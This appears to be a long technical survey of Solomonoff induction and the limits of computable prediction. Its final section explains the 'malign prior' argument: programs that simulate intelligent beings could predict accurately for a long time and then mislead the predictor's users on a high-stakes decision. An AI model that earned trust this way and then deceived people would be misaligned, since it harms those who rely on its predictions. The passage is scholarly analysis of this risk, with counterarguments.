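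No computable predictor does well on every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, we can build a sequence against it one bit at a time. At each step, we run the predictor on the bits so far and add the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or a 1 if there is a tie. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the added bit never has a probability above 1/2. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. The predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that runs the same procedure has no loss.

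Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple example.

| Step | Laplace's probability for a 1 | Bit added | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The result is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. Laplace's rule uses only how many of the bits so far were 1s, so it can't detect the alternation. After 100 bits its total loss is 103.0 bits, while a predictor that always gives probability 1/2 loses 100.

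Adding an alternating source to the mixture of a fair coin and an all-ones source lets it learn 1010… after a single mistake, but it still fails on another sequence. The mixture initially gives a 1 probability 0.75, so the sequence built against it starts with a 0. This rules out both deterministic sources and leaves only the coin, which gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every later step. The construction breaks these ties with a 1, so the sequence is 0111…, and the mixture loses one bit on each of those 1s, however many it sees.

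Randomizing the predictor's guesses doesn't help either. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that a program can simulate such a predictor, estimate the probability of each guess to any desired accuracy, and output the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess, so that the predictor does no better than coin flipping.

Putnam thought that ordinary scientific method could succeed where Carnap's formula failed. A scientist can go through hypotheses in the order people propose them and use the first one that fits all the data so far. If anybody proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientist will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, following an earlier analysis by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that this method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. If a program generates the hypotheses, then the program and the scientist's rule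 together form a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it. No program can generate a supply that contains every computable hypothesis. A mixture predictor with access to the same supply as the scientist would also find the true hypothesis, so Putnam's argument gives no reason to prefer the scientist's method to Carnap's.

One of Putnam's examples was a law that applies only at prime-numbered positions in a sequence. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and proposed that a predictor need only cover laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes immediately before it. This gives up universality, but a fast computable predictor can cover almost exactly this class.

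### Why Levin's semimeasures only partly escape

Mathematicians had already met the same obstacle with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that have a value at every whole number. We could then define a new function whose value at i is one more than the i-th function's value at i. This function would also be computable and have a value at every whole number, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. A program can list all programs if it includes those that run forever on some inputs. The contradiction then disappears because the i-th program may never return a value at i, so there may be nothing to add one to.

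Levin's semimeasures, which programs can approximate from below, avoid the problem in the same way. A program can list them, and M is one of them even though it dominates them all.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of Putnam's construction to prove that M is not computable. If M were computable, we could build a sequence in which each bit is the one M gives the lower probability. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t), which tends to zero as t grows. But the sequence would also be computable, so by dominance M's probability for those bits would stay above some fixed positive number, which is a contradiction.

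Levin replaced "computable" with "approximable from below", but this does not reconcile Putnam's conditions. The weaker property belongs to the probabilities of whole strings, whereas a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can produce rising estimates of both probabilities, but the ratio of those estimates can rise or fall. If the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) go from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.10 and 0.25, and then to 0.15 and 0.25, the estimated prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then rises to 0.6.

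Leike and Hutter proved that no better program avoids this problem, because the predictions cannot be approximated from below. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof. If some program could approximate the predictions from below, we could run it on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, in parallel, until its estimate for another 1 exceeds 1/2 on one of them. This must happen eventually, because the Solomonoff predictor converges on the sequence of all 1s. An estimate from below can only rise, so the true prediction also exceeds 1/2. We then add a 0 after that string and start again with a new run of 1s. Repeating this gives a computable sequence in which, infinitely often, the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2 and the next symbol is a 0. The predictor therefore never converges on this sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

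The proof is close to Putnam's original argument. Putnam required only that one could calculate how many more confirming observations would raise a true hypothesis's probability above 1/2, not that the probabilities themselves be computable.

The predictions are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value but cannot show how close they are. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any time for a provisional answer. They regard limit-computability as the least that any ideal model should offer, because an ordinary program cannot approximate anything beyond it. Solomonoff's rescaled predictor is limit-computable, but if we remove from M the contributions of all programs that stop printing, the resulting probabilities are not even limit-computable on some reference machines.

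Anyone who uses the approximations has to decide when to stop and predict. Sterkenburg observes that if a program makes this decision, the result is a computable predictor, which some computable sequence defeats. Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method doesn't yield a best one either. For any such predictor, the same construction, carried out with a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem, produces a limit-computable sequence that defeats it. Sterkenburg shows that the problem recurs at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable.

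The conflict between generality and computability also affects theories that give probabilities to statements instead of bit sequences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies inductive logics whose language contains arithmetic, as Putnam thought the language of science must. One well-known framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. If a formula of arithmetic defined these probabilities, it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The probabilities are therefore much further from computable than Solomonoff's. The paper then weakens the framework so that it refers to what is provable instead of what is true. This makes the probabilities definable in arithmetic, but still not computable.

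### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg proved that a short program cannot even learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, so its failures are not limited to sequences too complicated to matter. As in Belot's simplest case, his predictors output a single prediction for the next bit and learn a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes on it. They have unlimited time, memory and data.

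Short predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless 0s, although the shortest program for such a sequence almost certainly has about a million bits. But no short predictor can learn every sequence of moderate complexity. For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong by running it and outputting the opposite of each guess. This program contains the predictor and a few extra instructions, which take c bits. A predictor of k bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most k + c. If it learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, then k must be greater than n − c. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore have nearly a million bits itself.

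Slightly more than n bits are also enough. Let h be the number of programs with at most n bits that print forever. Legg's predictor has h built in, because without it the predictor could not distinguish a slow program from one that will never print again. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then copies its prediction from the first of these whose output matches the data. Early on, the h programs may include a few that will later stop printing. Eventually only programs that print forever produce enough bits, and the predictor settles on a correct one. Storing h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

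Only sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute need a complex predictor, and Legg describes them as practically impossible to compute. Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program produces the n-th bit within 2^n steps for all large n. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first one, in a fixed order, that reproduces the data. The time limit makes h unnecessary. Any computable function that grows faster than 2^n would also work as the limit.

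So the theorem allows a short learning algorithm that eventually learns to predict every sequence a real process is likely to compute. But such an algorithm may take far too long to run. After only 100 bits, Legg's short predictor has about 2^101 programs to run for up to 2^101 steps each. A predictor that is both short and fast still fails on some sequence that is nearly as short to describe and nearly as fast to generate, because reversing each predicted bit takes almost no extra time. Legg notes that the argument therefore works for any measure of complexity that also counts computation.

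In Legg's theorem, a predictor's length also includes everything it has stored. A short learning rule becomes a long predictor once it has stored what it learned from a large library, so the theorem does not rule out simple rules that produce powerful predictors from data.

Legg's other main theorem limits what can be proved about predictors. Take a formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, and assume that it proves nothing false. For every n above some threshold, the system contains no proof that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. The proof uses a program that searches through all proofs in the system until it finds one that establishes this for some predictor, and then prints that predictor. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. If it succeeded, it would be a short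 description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that the threshold is around n = 1000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

The predictor with the built-in number h shows how this can happen. For any n, h is one of finitely many numbers, so we could list finitely many programs and know that at least one is powerful, but above the threshold no proof can identify a powerful one.

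Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem supports this less strongly than it may appear, because it concerns guarantees that cover every sequence of a given complexity, including those that take extremely long to compute. The guarantee for sequences computable within 2^n steps has a short, ordinary proof. Mathematics can still establish a great deal about predictors for restricted classes, and the useful way to compare computable predictors is by which class each one covers and how much extra loss and computation it requires.

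### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting covers the kind of law that Carnap was willing to consider, and it is fast. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens introduced it as a compression method in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995). Its candidate sources are trees that use the most recent bits, called the context, to choose a biased coin for the next bit. For example, one tree uses one coin if the last bit was 1, another if the last two bits were 10, and a third if they were 00.

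The method has to learn both the biases and the shape of the tree, and *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) clearly explains how. For each coin it uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which is closely related to Laplace's rule. If n bits have followed a context and k of them were 1s, the estimator assigns a probability of (k + 1/2)/(n + 1) to the next bit being 1. On any sequence of n bits, its loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits.

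A tree whose shape takes n bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−n), so larger trees generally get less weight. The description has a 1 for each point where the tree branches and a 0 for each point where it stops before the maximum depth D. With D = 3, the three-coin tree has the description 10100 and therefore a weight of 2^(−5).

There are 5 possible trees for D = 2, 677 for D = 4 and 458,330 for D = 5, so averaging them one by one soon becomes impossible. The method obtains the same average from a recursion:

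W(c) = ½ · KT(c) + ½ · W(0c) · W(1c)

Here KT(c) is the probability that a single coin gives to all the bits that followed context c, and 0c and 1c are the two contexts that extend c one bit further into the past. At the maximum depth D, W(c) is KT(c). W for the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole string. Each new bit affects only D + 1 contexts, so processing n bits takes time proportional to nD.

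With D = 1 there are two trees. One uses the same coin for every bit, and the other uses one coin after a 0 and another after a 1. Suppose the data are 1010…, the sequence that Laplace's rule failed to predict, and that a 0 came just before the first bit. After four bits, the single coin has produced two 1s and two 0s and gives the string a probability of 3/128. In the other tree, the coin for context 0 has produced 11 and the coin for context 1 has produced 00. Each pair has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so this tree gives the string a probability of 9/64. The recursion gives ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 9/64 = 21/256, a loss of 3.61 bits.

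| Bits seen | Loss with one coin | Loss with two coins | Loss of context tree weighting | Its probability that the alternation continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5.42 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 9.87 | 3.74 | 4.72 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 18.35 | 4.70 | 5.70 | 0.94 |

Each tree has weight 1/2, so the mixture's loss is at most one bit more than the better tree's. The remaining loss comes from learning the biases of the two coins and grows only logarithmically.

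The general guarantee has the same two parts. Compared with any tree of depth at most D that has s coins with the best possible biases, the extra loss on n bits (for n ≥ s) is at most

Γ + s · (½ log₂(n/s) + 1)

where Γ is the length of the tree's description. An arithmetic coder adds up to two bits. For the three-coin tree with D = 3, the extra loss on a million bits is at most about 35.5 bits. This bound holds for every individual sequence, with no averaging. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) sets the method's guarantee beside a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved for sources of this type. The lower bound also grows as ½ log₂ n bits per coin, so for this class there is little left to gain.

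The method can do badly outside the class. If the 1s occur exactly at the prime-numbered positions, the gaps between them have no upper limit, and no fixed number of recent bits is enough to locate the next 1. The method's loss keeps growing, while a short program predicts the sequence perfectly. Putnam's construction also yields a sequence on which the method loses at least one bit at every step, and generating that sequence takes little more time than running the method.

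Veness and his co-authors made the class somewhat larger by replacing the averaging step with one that allows the best model to change over time. With N models and m changes between them in a sequence of n bits, switching adds at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits. For two models and one change in a million bits, that is about 42 bits. The running time grows at the same rate as before, and the new version consistently achieved better compression on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files. Other procedures still use the original method as a component. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026), for example, applies it to sequences over any finite alphabet.

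### Minimum description length

A mixture keeps all of its candidates, whereas minimum description length prediction selects one. The method, which Rissanen developed from the late 1970s, describes data in two parts. The first part specifies a source and the second encodes the data with that source's probabilities. If the description of source S takes log₂(1/w(S)) bits, the method chooses the source with the smallest value of

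log₂(1/w(S)) + log₂(1/S(x))

and uses its predictions. This is the source that contributes the largest term to the mixture's sum.

In the three-source example, the coin's description takes 1 bit and the alternating source's takes 3. After 1010, the coin's total is 1 + 4 = 5 bits and the alternating source's is 3 + 0 = 3, so the method that selects a single source chooses the alternating one and assigns probability 1 to the next bit being 1. The mixture assigns that outcome probability 0.9. If the next bit is 0, the mixture's log loss is 3.3 bits and the single-source method's is infinite.

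Selection can also lead to many more mistakes. Suppose all the candidates are deterministic and the true one has weight w. Each mistake eliminates the candidate in use, and at most 1/w candidates can have weight w or more, so selection makes at most 1/w − 1 mistakes. A mixture makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. For w = 1/1024, the limits are 1,023 for selection and 10 for the mixture.

The larger number can occur. Take 1,024 sequences with equal weights. One is all 0s, and each of the others has a single 1, at a different position from 1 to 1,023. Suppose the true sequence is all 0s and the method breaks ties in favour of the candidate whose 1 comes earliest. It predicts a 1 at position 1, then at position 2, and so on, and is wrong 1,023 times in a row. The mixture never gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, and its total loss is exactly 10 bits.

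With deterministic candidates, this method works like Putnam's scientist, who uses the first surviving hypothesis on a list, except that the list is ordered by description length. Legg notes that the method can be viewed as a computable approximation to Solomonoff prediction, but that it learns from data much less efficiently and that the chosen coding scheme limits its power. With a short list of computable candidates, the method takes as much computation as running them all. If the candidates include every program, no algorithm can reliably find the shortest description, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

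### Speed priors

A much wider class becomes accessible if the weights take running time into account. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a computable alternative to Solomonoff's weights that penalises slow programs. It is based on a procedure that, in phase i, runs every program p of length ℓ(p) ≤ i for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A string has a high probability if short programs print it in an early phase.

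Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general loss bounds for such predictors and introduced a variant of their own. Up to constant factors, a program of length ℓ that takes t steps to print the string contributes:

- 2^(−ℓ) to Solomonoff's M
- 2^(−ℓ)/t to the variant by Filan and his co-authors
- 2^(−2ℓ)/t to Schmidhuber's speed prior

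Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 20 bits long and runs for 2^30 (about a billion) steps. The other is 35 bits long and runs for 2^10 (about a thousand) steps. In M, the shorter program gets 32,768 times the weight of the faster one. In the newer variant, the faster program gets 32 times the weight of the shorter one. Schmidhuber's version squares the penalty for length, so the shorter program again gets more weight, by a factor of 1,024.

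The newer variant works for every source whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the string's length. Dominance then holds in a weaker form. The variant gives a string of n bits at least the source's probability divided by a polynomial in n, because the time needed to generate the string also lowers its probability. The logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n, so the divergence D from the true source can now grow logarithmically, whereas for M it is bounded by a constant. The earlier bound on excess decision loss, 2D + 2√(L · D), still holds with this larger D. On a deterministic sequence that a program computes in polynomial time, the predictor makes only about log n mistakes in n bits, up to a constant factor that depends on the sequence.

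Schmidhuber's prior has the same guarantee on deterministic sequences, but the proof fails for random sources because of the squared penalty. The resulting bound on the divergence grows with the randomness in the data. For a fair coin it grows in proportion to n, which is too fast to guarantee anything. Filan and his co-authors left open whether the better bound holds for random sources, and suspected that it doesn't.

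Both predictors are computable but extremely slow. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior for a string of n bits may take about 2n phases, or roughly 2^(2n) steps. The newer variant may need exponentially many phases in n, which makes its running time doubly exponential. If a program can compute the sequence in polynomial time, approximating Schmidhuber's prior on the sequence's initial segments also takes only polynomial time, and the upper bound for the newer variant falls to exponential time.

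Neither predictor can run in polynomial time on every string, again by Putnam's argument. If one could, we could build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability, and this sequence would also be computable in polynomial time. The loss bound would then allow only about log n mistakes in n bits, but the predictor would be wrong on every bit.

A predictor can run in polynomial time if limits on the sources are fixed in advance. Filan and his co-authors describe a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk, who considered sources that programs can calculate within a chosen polynomial time while reading only a logarithmic amount of information. For any such choice, Vovk constructed a predictor that learns all of these sources and itself runs in polynomial time. The guarantee no longer applies if the actual source needs a polynomial of higher degree than the one chosen.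 A speed prior doesn't require choosing a polynomial, but it takes exponential time or worse.

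## Objections to the ideal as a standard: the reference machine, guidance and the contents of the prior

Nobody can run the Solomonoff predictor, but it could still be a standard for judging the learners that people do run. For that purpose, its predictions should not depend too much on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. It should also help people decide between methods and be safe to rely on when a decision matters. For each requirement, critics have disputed that the predictor meets it.

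### How much the reference machine matters

By the invariance theorem, an object's complexity on machine U exceeds its complexity on machine V by at most c bits, where c is the length of an interpreter for V on U. A matching result holds for the predictors built on the two machines:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x)

On any sequence, the total loss of the predictor built on U is therefore at most c bits more than that of the predictor built on V.

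Suppose a source has a 100-bit program on V, and its shortest program on U is the interpreter plus those 100 bits.

| Length of the interpreter in bits | Limit on total squared error | Factor by which the prior weight falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 38.1 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 52.0 | about 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 381.2 | about 10^301 |

A 50-bit interpreter raises the error limit by half. It also removes nearly all of the source's prior weight, so the data must supply 50 more bits of evidence to make up for it. This hardly matters in a long stream, since an extra loss of 50 bits over a million bits of data is 0.00005 per bit. But on a string of 40 bits the guarantee is useless, because a predictor that always gives probability 1/2 loses only 40 bits in total.

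This leaves room for almost any prediction from short data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) considers a string of ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, so a predictor whose "natural" machine uses such a language predicts another 0. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. The name alludes to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and which description is simpler depends on which words a language takes as basic.

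A gruesome machine is easy to construct. If its first input bit is 0, it prints ten 0s followed by endless 1s. If the first bit is 1, it imitates the natural machine on the rest of the input. Suppose the natural machine's predictor gives ten 0s a probability of 0.100 and eleven 0s a probability of 0.098. After ten 0s, it gives another 0 a probability of 0.98. The gruesome machine's predictor gives ten 0s a probability of 1/2 + 0.050 = 0.550 and eleven 0s a probability of 0.049, so after ten 0s it gives another 0 a probability of only about 0.09.

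If the next bit is a 0, the special program is eliminated, and the two predictors agree from then on. Over the eleven bits, the gruesome predictor has lost 4.35 bits and the natural one 3.35. The difference cannot exceed one bit on any sequence, so the error bound gives almost no reason to reject the gruesome machine. Other machines make the switch after eleven 0s, or after a million, and no finite run of 0s refutes them all.

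Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short string and any finite continuation, some choice of reference machine yields a prediction of that continuation. They consider this a problem only for short strings, since the predictions become independent of the machine as the data grow. Sterkenburg points out that this depends on the order of the choices. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, its complexities per bit on the two machines converge, but if we fix the sequence first, its complexities on two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount.

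Rathmanner and Hutter propose using background knowledge to reduce the effect of the choice of reference machine. We can put earlier observations, or even all of scientific knowledge, in front of the new data and predict the continuation of the whole string. Because the combined string is long, the machine should make little difference. We can also supply this knowledge as extra input when measuring the complexity of each source.

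This remedy works well when the machines are close to each other. If each has a 50-bit interpreter for the other, their predictors' total losses over an entire library differ by at most 50 bits, so the predictors must nearly agree on most of it. The remedy fails for a machine with a short program that prints the whole library and then something absurd. An ordinary machine would need an enormous interpreter to imitate that one, so the remedy is sound only if we have some reason to stay close to ordinary machines. Even for close machines, the bound doesn't determine where the disagreement occurs, so two predictors could agree on the whole library and differ on the first question about a new subject.

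### The search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, hoping that unnatural machines would generally be hard to simulate. For example, an ordinary machine gives a string of a million coin flips a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints that string when its input is 0 and simulates the ordinary machine when its input begins with 1, so it gives the string a probability above 1/2. The second machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the first, but the first needs about a million bits to simulate the second, because its input has to contain the string.

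Müller defined a random walk that visits only universal machines, to turn this idea into probabilities. After a machine reads one bit, it processes the rest of its input as some other machine would process a whole input, so each random bit is a step from one machine to another. If the machines had probabilities that further steps left unchanged (a stationary distribution), those probabilities could measure how natural each machine is. Averaging a string's probability over all machines with these weights would then give a value that doesn't depend on any single machine.

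Müller proved that no such distribution exists by constructing an endless chain of universal machines. The walk moves from the first machine to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so with at least that probability the walk follows the chain forever and never returns to its starting point.

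The method works for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the word and the fixed machine.

No such set is uniquely natural, because of a symmetry. If we rename every machine's outputs using a computable rule that maps all strings one for one onto all strings, the machines imitate each other exactly as before. If the set of all universal machines had a stationary distribution, a string would therefore have the same probability as infinitely many renamed versions of it, which is impossible unless they all have probability zero. If a restricted set has a stationary distribution, the renamed set has one too and is an equally good candidate. In Müller's example, one person encodes the state of a box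 of gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities, another does the reverse, and neither order is more correct.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, but his theorems cover only his own random walk. Someone could propose a criterion that treats renamed machines differently, such as the number of instructions in a machine's table. That criterion would need a separate defence, because the count depends on which instructions one takes as basic.

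*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* ranks identifying natural machines as the hardest problem on its list. It suggests the more modest aim of collecting desirable properties and showing that at least one machine has them all. After Müller's attempt, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) still found that "no answer is in sight". The choice of machine matters even more for agents that act, because their early mistakes may be irreversible.

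### Whether a gold standard gives guidance

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his probabilities could be "a kind of 'Gold standard'" for systems of induction even though no program can compute them. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this view by arguing that, for practical purposes, an incomputable ideal differs little from one that is computable but hopelessly slow. They use the example of chess, where searching every possible continuation would give perfect play but no computer could finish the search. Chess programs search a small fraction of the continuations and estimate the rest, and in 1997 one of them, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Similarly, chemists use approximations to quantum electrodynamics because the full theory is too laborious for most problems.

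They also describe an application in which replacing an incomputable quantity with a rough estimate worked well. Let K(x|y) be the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can read y. The distance between two objects can then be defined as

max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

which is close to 0 for identical objects and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Researchers estimated these lengths with ordinary file compressors. With this method they reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from DNA, and a family tree of more than 50 languages.

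In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues call Solomonoff induction a "compelling theoretical foundation" for constructing an ideal universal prediction system. Sterkenburg, who quotes them, explains that one usually approximates the ideal by limiting quantities such as the number of computation steps, and recovers the original definition as the limits go to infinity. On this view, machine learning could be getting closer to the ideal as its resources grow.

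Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to a Solomonoff predictor on some universal machine. For example, a predictor might always give 90% probability to the opposite of the last bit. We can build a universal machine that gives this predictor the one-bit code 0 and begins the code of every other predictor with a thousand 1s. An approximation limited to codes of up to a thousand bits then contains only this predictor. Raising the limit would eventually bring in all the others, so the predictor is formally a first stage in approximating a Solomonoff predictor.

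The comparison with chess fails here because all chess programs approximate the same game tree, whereas there are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors. The theoretical case for each predictor is the same, that it converges on every computable source. Sterkenburg notes that any computable approximation loses this property. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another over the short term.

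Sterkenburg doubts that the theory can be defended as recommending simplicity, because the convergence proof needs only dominance and it isn't clear what simplicity adds. The definition doesn't depend on program length either. Feeding the universal machines flips of a suitably biased coin instead of a fair one gives exactly the same class of semimeasures, although an input's probability then no longer depends on its length alone.

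A mixture over infinitely many sources must favour some of them, because it has to give nearly all of them very little weight. But which sources it favours again depends on the reference machine, and they need not be ones that anybody would call simple.

Sterkenburg also asks why, if we give up computability, we should not mix all sources with computable probabilities. Such a mixture would be just as reliable on those sources and would avoid semimeasures. He concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He thinks it is more useful to study the inductive bias that every actual learner has.

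His criticism is stronger against the ideal as a guide to design than as a measure of how much a learner has missed. Suppose a learner loses 100,000 bits more on a large file than some predictor whose program is 10,000 bits long. The Solomonoff predictor's loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 10,000 bits plus a constant, so the learner's regret against the ideal is at least 90,000 bits minus the constant. Switching to a reference machine close to the first changes this result little. The comparison also counts the length of the better predictor's program, so a program can't do better just by storing the file. But someone has to find the better predictor first, and the theory offers no practical way to do so.

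### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction often answer the objection about the reference machine by saying that all Solomonoff predictors converge to the same predictions. They answer the objection about computability by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

The ideal predictors converge because any two of them dominate each other, and so give probability zero to the same events. Neth assumes that their probabilities have been rescaled to add up to one, and applies a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. It follows that as the predictors see more of the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, including events in the infinite future, almost surely shrinks to zero.

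By Putnam's argument, however, a computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that in such cases the second approximation must give a positive probability to polarization, meaning that the shared data drive the two approximations towards maximal disagreement.

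For example, one predictor always gives probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0. Another splits its weight equally between this predictor and a source that produces only 0s. After ten 0s, the second predictor gives probability 1024/1025 to the hypothesis that all later bits will be 0s. The first gives that hypothesis probability zero, no matter how many 0s it has seen.

Much better predictors can also polarize. Context tree weighting never fully learns the sequence with 1s at exactly the prime-numbered positions. If we mix it with a source that produces this sequence, the new predictor does learn it. The two predictors then keep disagreeing sharply at prime positions, although both are computable and either could be taken for an approximation of a Solomonoff predictor.

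Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same events. They would then converge, but they would also all rule out certain computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff prediction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

A defender could also say that one's real probabilities are the incomputable ones, and that the approximations are only tools for estimating them. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but he doubts that any physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since such an agent seems able to represent and act on only computable ones.

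A better reply is to accept a limit on computation. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs below a chosen length and running time. Its loss exceeds that of any predictor within these limits by at most the length of that predictor's program, and the choice of machine has only a limited effect. Two such versions on different machines therefore both learn any source that fits within both sets of limits. They can disagree permanently only on data that at least one of them doesn't cover.

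The limit is an assumption about the world, so this reply gives up universality. If the limit is generous, though, the assumption is weaker than those behind most statistical models, and people can state it openly. Neth's argument doesn't count against this position. He writes that the argument raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who already think a prior expresses somebody's assumptions. The argument does refute the claim that a usable prior can be free of assumptions.

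### The malign-prior argument

Another objection is that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign" because it includes short programs that simulate intelligent beings, who could predict correctly for a long time and then mislead the predictor's users at a chosen moment. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a forum post by nostalgebraist, traces this argument to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Mark Xu developed it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The debate has taken place mainly on internet forums, and abramdemski keeps an index of it in *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026.

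The first premise is that a short program can simulate a large universe. The physical laws and starting state of such a universe may take few bits to specify, and intelligent life may eventually develop in it. The simulation might have to run for an extremely long time, but Solomonoff's weights don't depend on running time.

The second premise is that a complete description of real data may be long. If the data come from a camera on Earth, a program that simulates physics must also specify where the camera is and how to read its signal.

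In a comment under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano described what the simulated beings might do. They discover that a very simple Turing machine, perhaps one with 22 states, would generate their physics, so they suspect that they exist inside somebody's Solomonoff predictor. They study what kinds of civilisation would use such predictors, and for which decisions. Then they arrange matter in their universe so that a simple rule for reading it would yield the data that the predictor's users expect, until a false prediction would serve the beings' aims.

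Unlikely steps in this story may add little to the length of the program. If the beings make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, this adds about 7 bits. If one civilisation in a million uses their kind of machine to define its prior, guessing the right kind adds about 20 bits. The beings can also concentrate on data that affect important decisions, whereas the honest program has to locate one particular camera.

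The argument is consistent with the convergence theorem. Suppose that the correct program for a deterministic stream has 1,000 bits and a malign program has 900. While both predict correctly, the malign program has 2^100 times as much weight. If it then predicts a 0 when the true bit is 1, a mixture of the two gives the true bit a probability of about 2^(−100) and loses about 100 bits. This error eliminates the malign program, but the regret bound allows a total loss of about 1,000 bits, so other malign programs could cause further errors. The predictor could give the true bit a probability below one in a thousand about 100 times, since each such error adds about 10 bits to the loss.

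A hundred errors hardly matter in a long stream of equally important predictions, but a single error can be dangerous when that prediction is far more important than the rest. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical case in which people use a predictor to learn what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, then act on the answer. Hutter's bounds on decision loss give little protection here because they require every loss to lie between 0 and 1. If the worst possible outcome counts as 1, the bounds still allow several disasters.

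The objection then depends on whether the malign programs are shorter than the honest ones. Michael Cohen, who wrote the post Christiano commented on, argues that the simulated beings cannot know how their universe produces output. The rules for a Turing machine's working tapes, which generate the simulated physics, are independent of the rules for its output tape, and nothing on the output tape affects the simulation. In Cohen's example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This gives 3^80 possible combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and the beings cannot improve their guess however intelligent they are.

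Cohen also doubts that rational beings would devote resources to such a guess, or pursue a minor goal just because a random choice with a 1% chance selected it. Each departure from sensible behaviour may take only a few bits, but Cohen thinks that together they leave almost nothing for the beings' intelligence to contribute.

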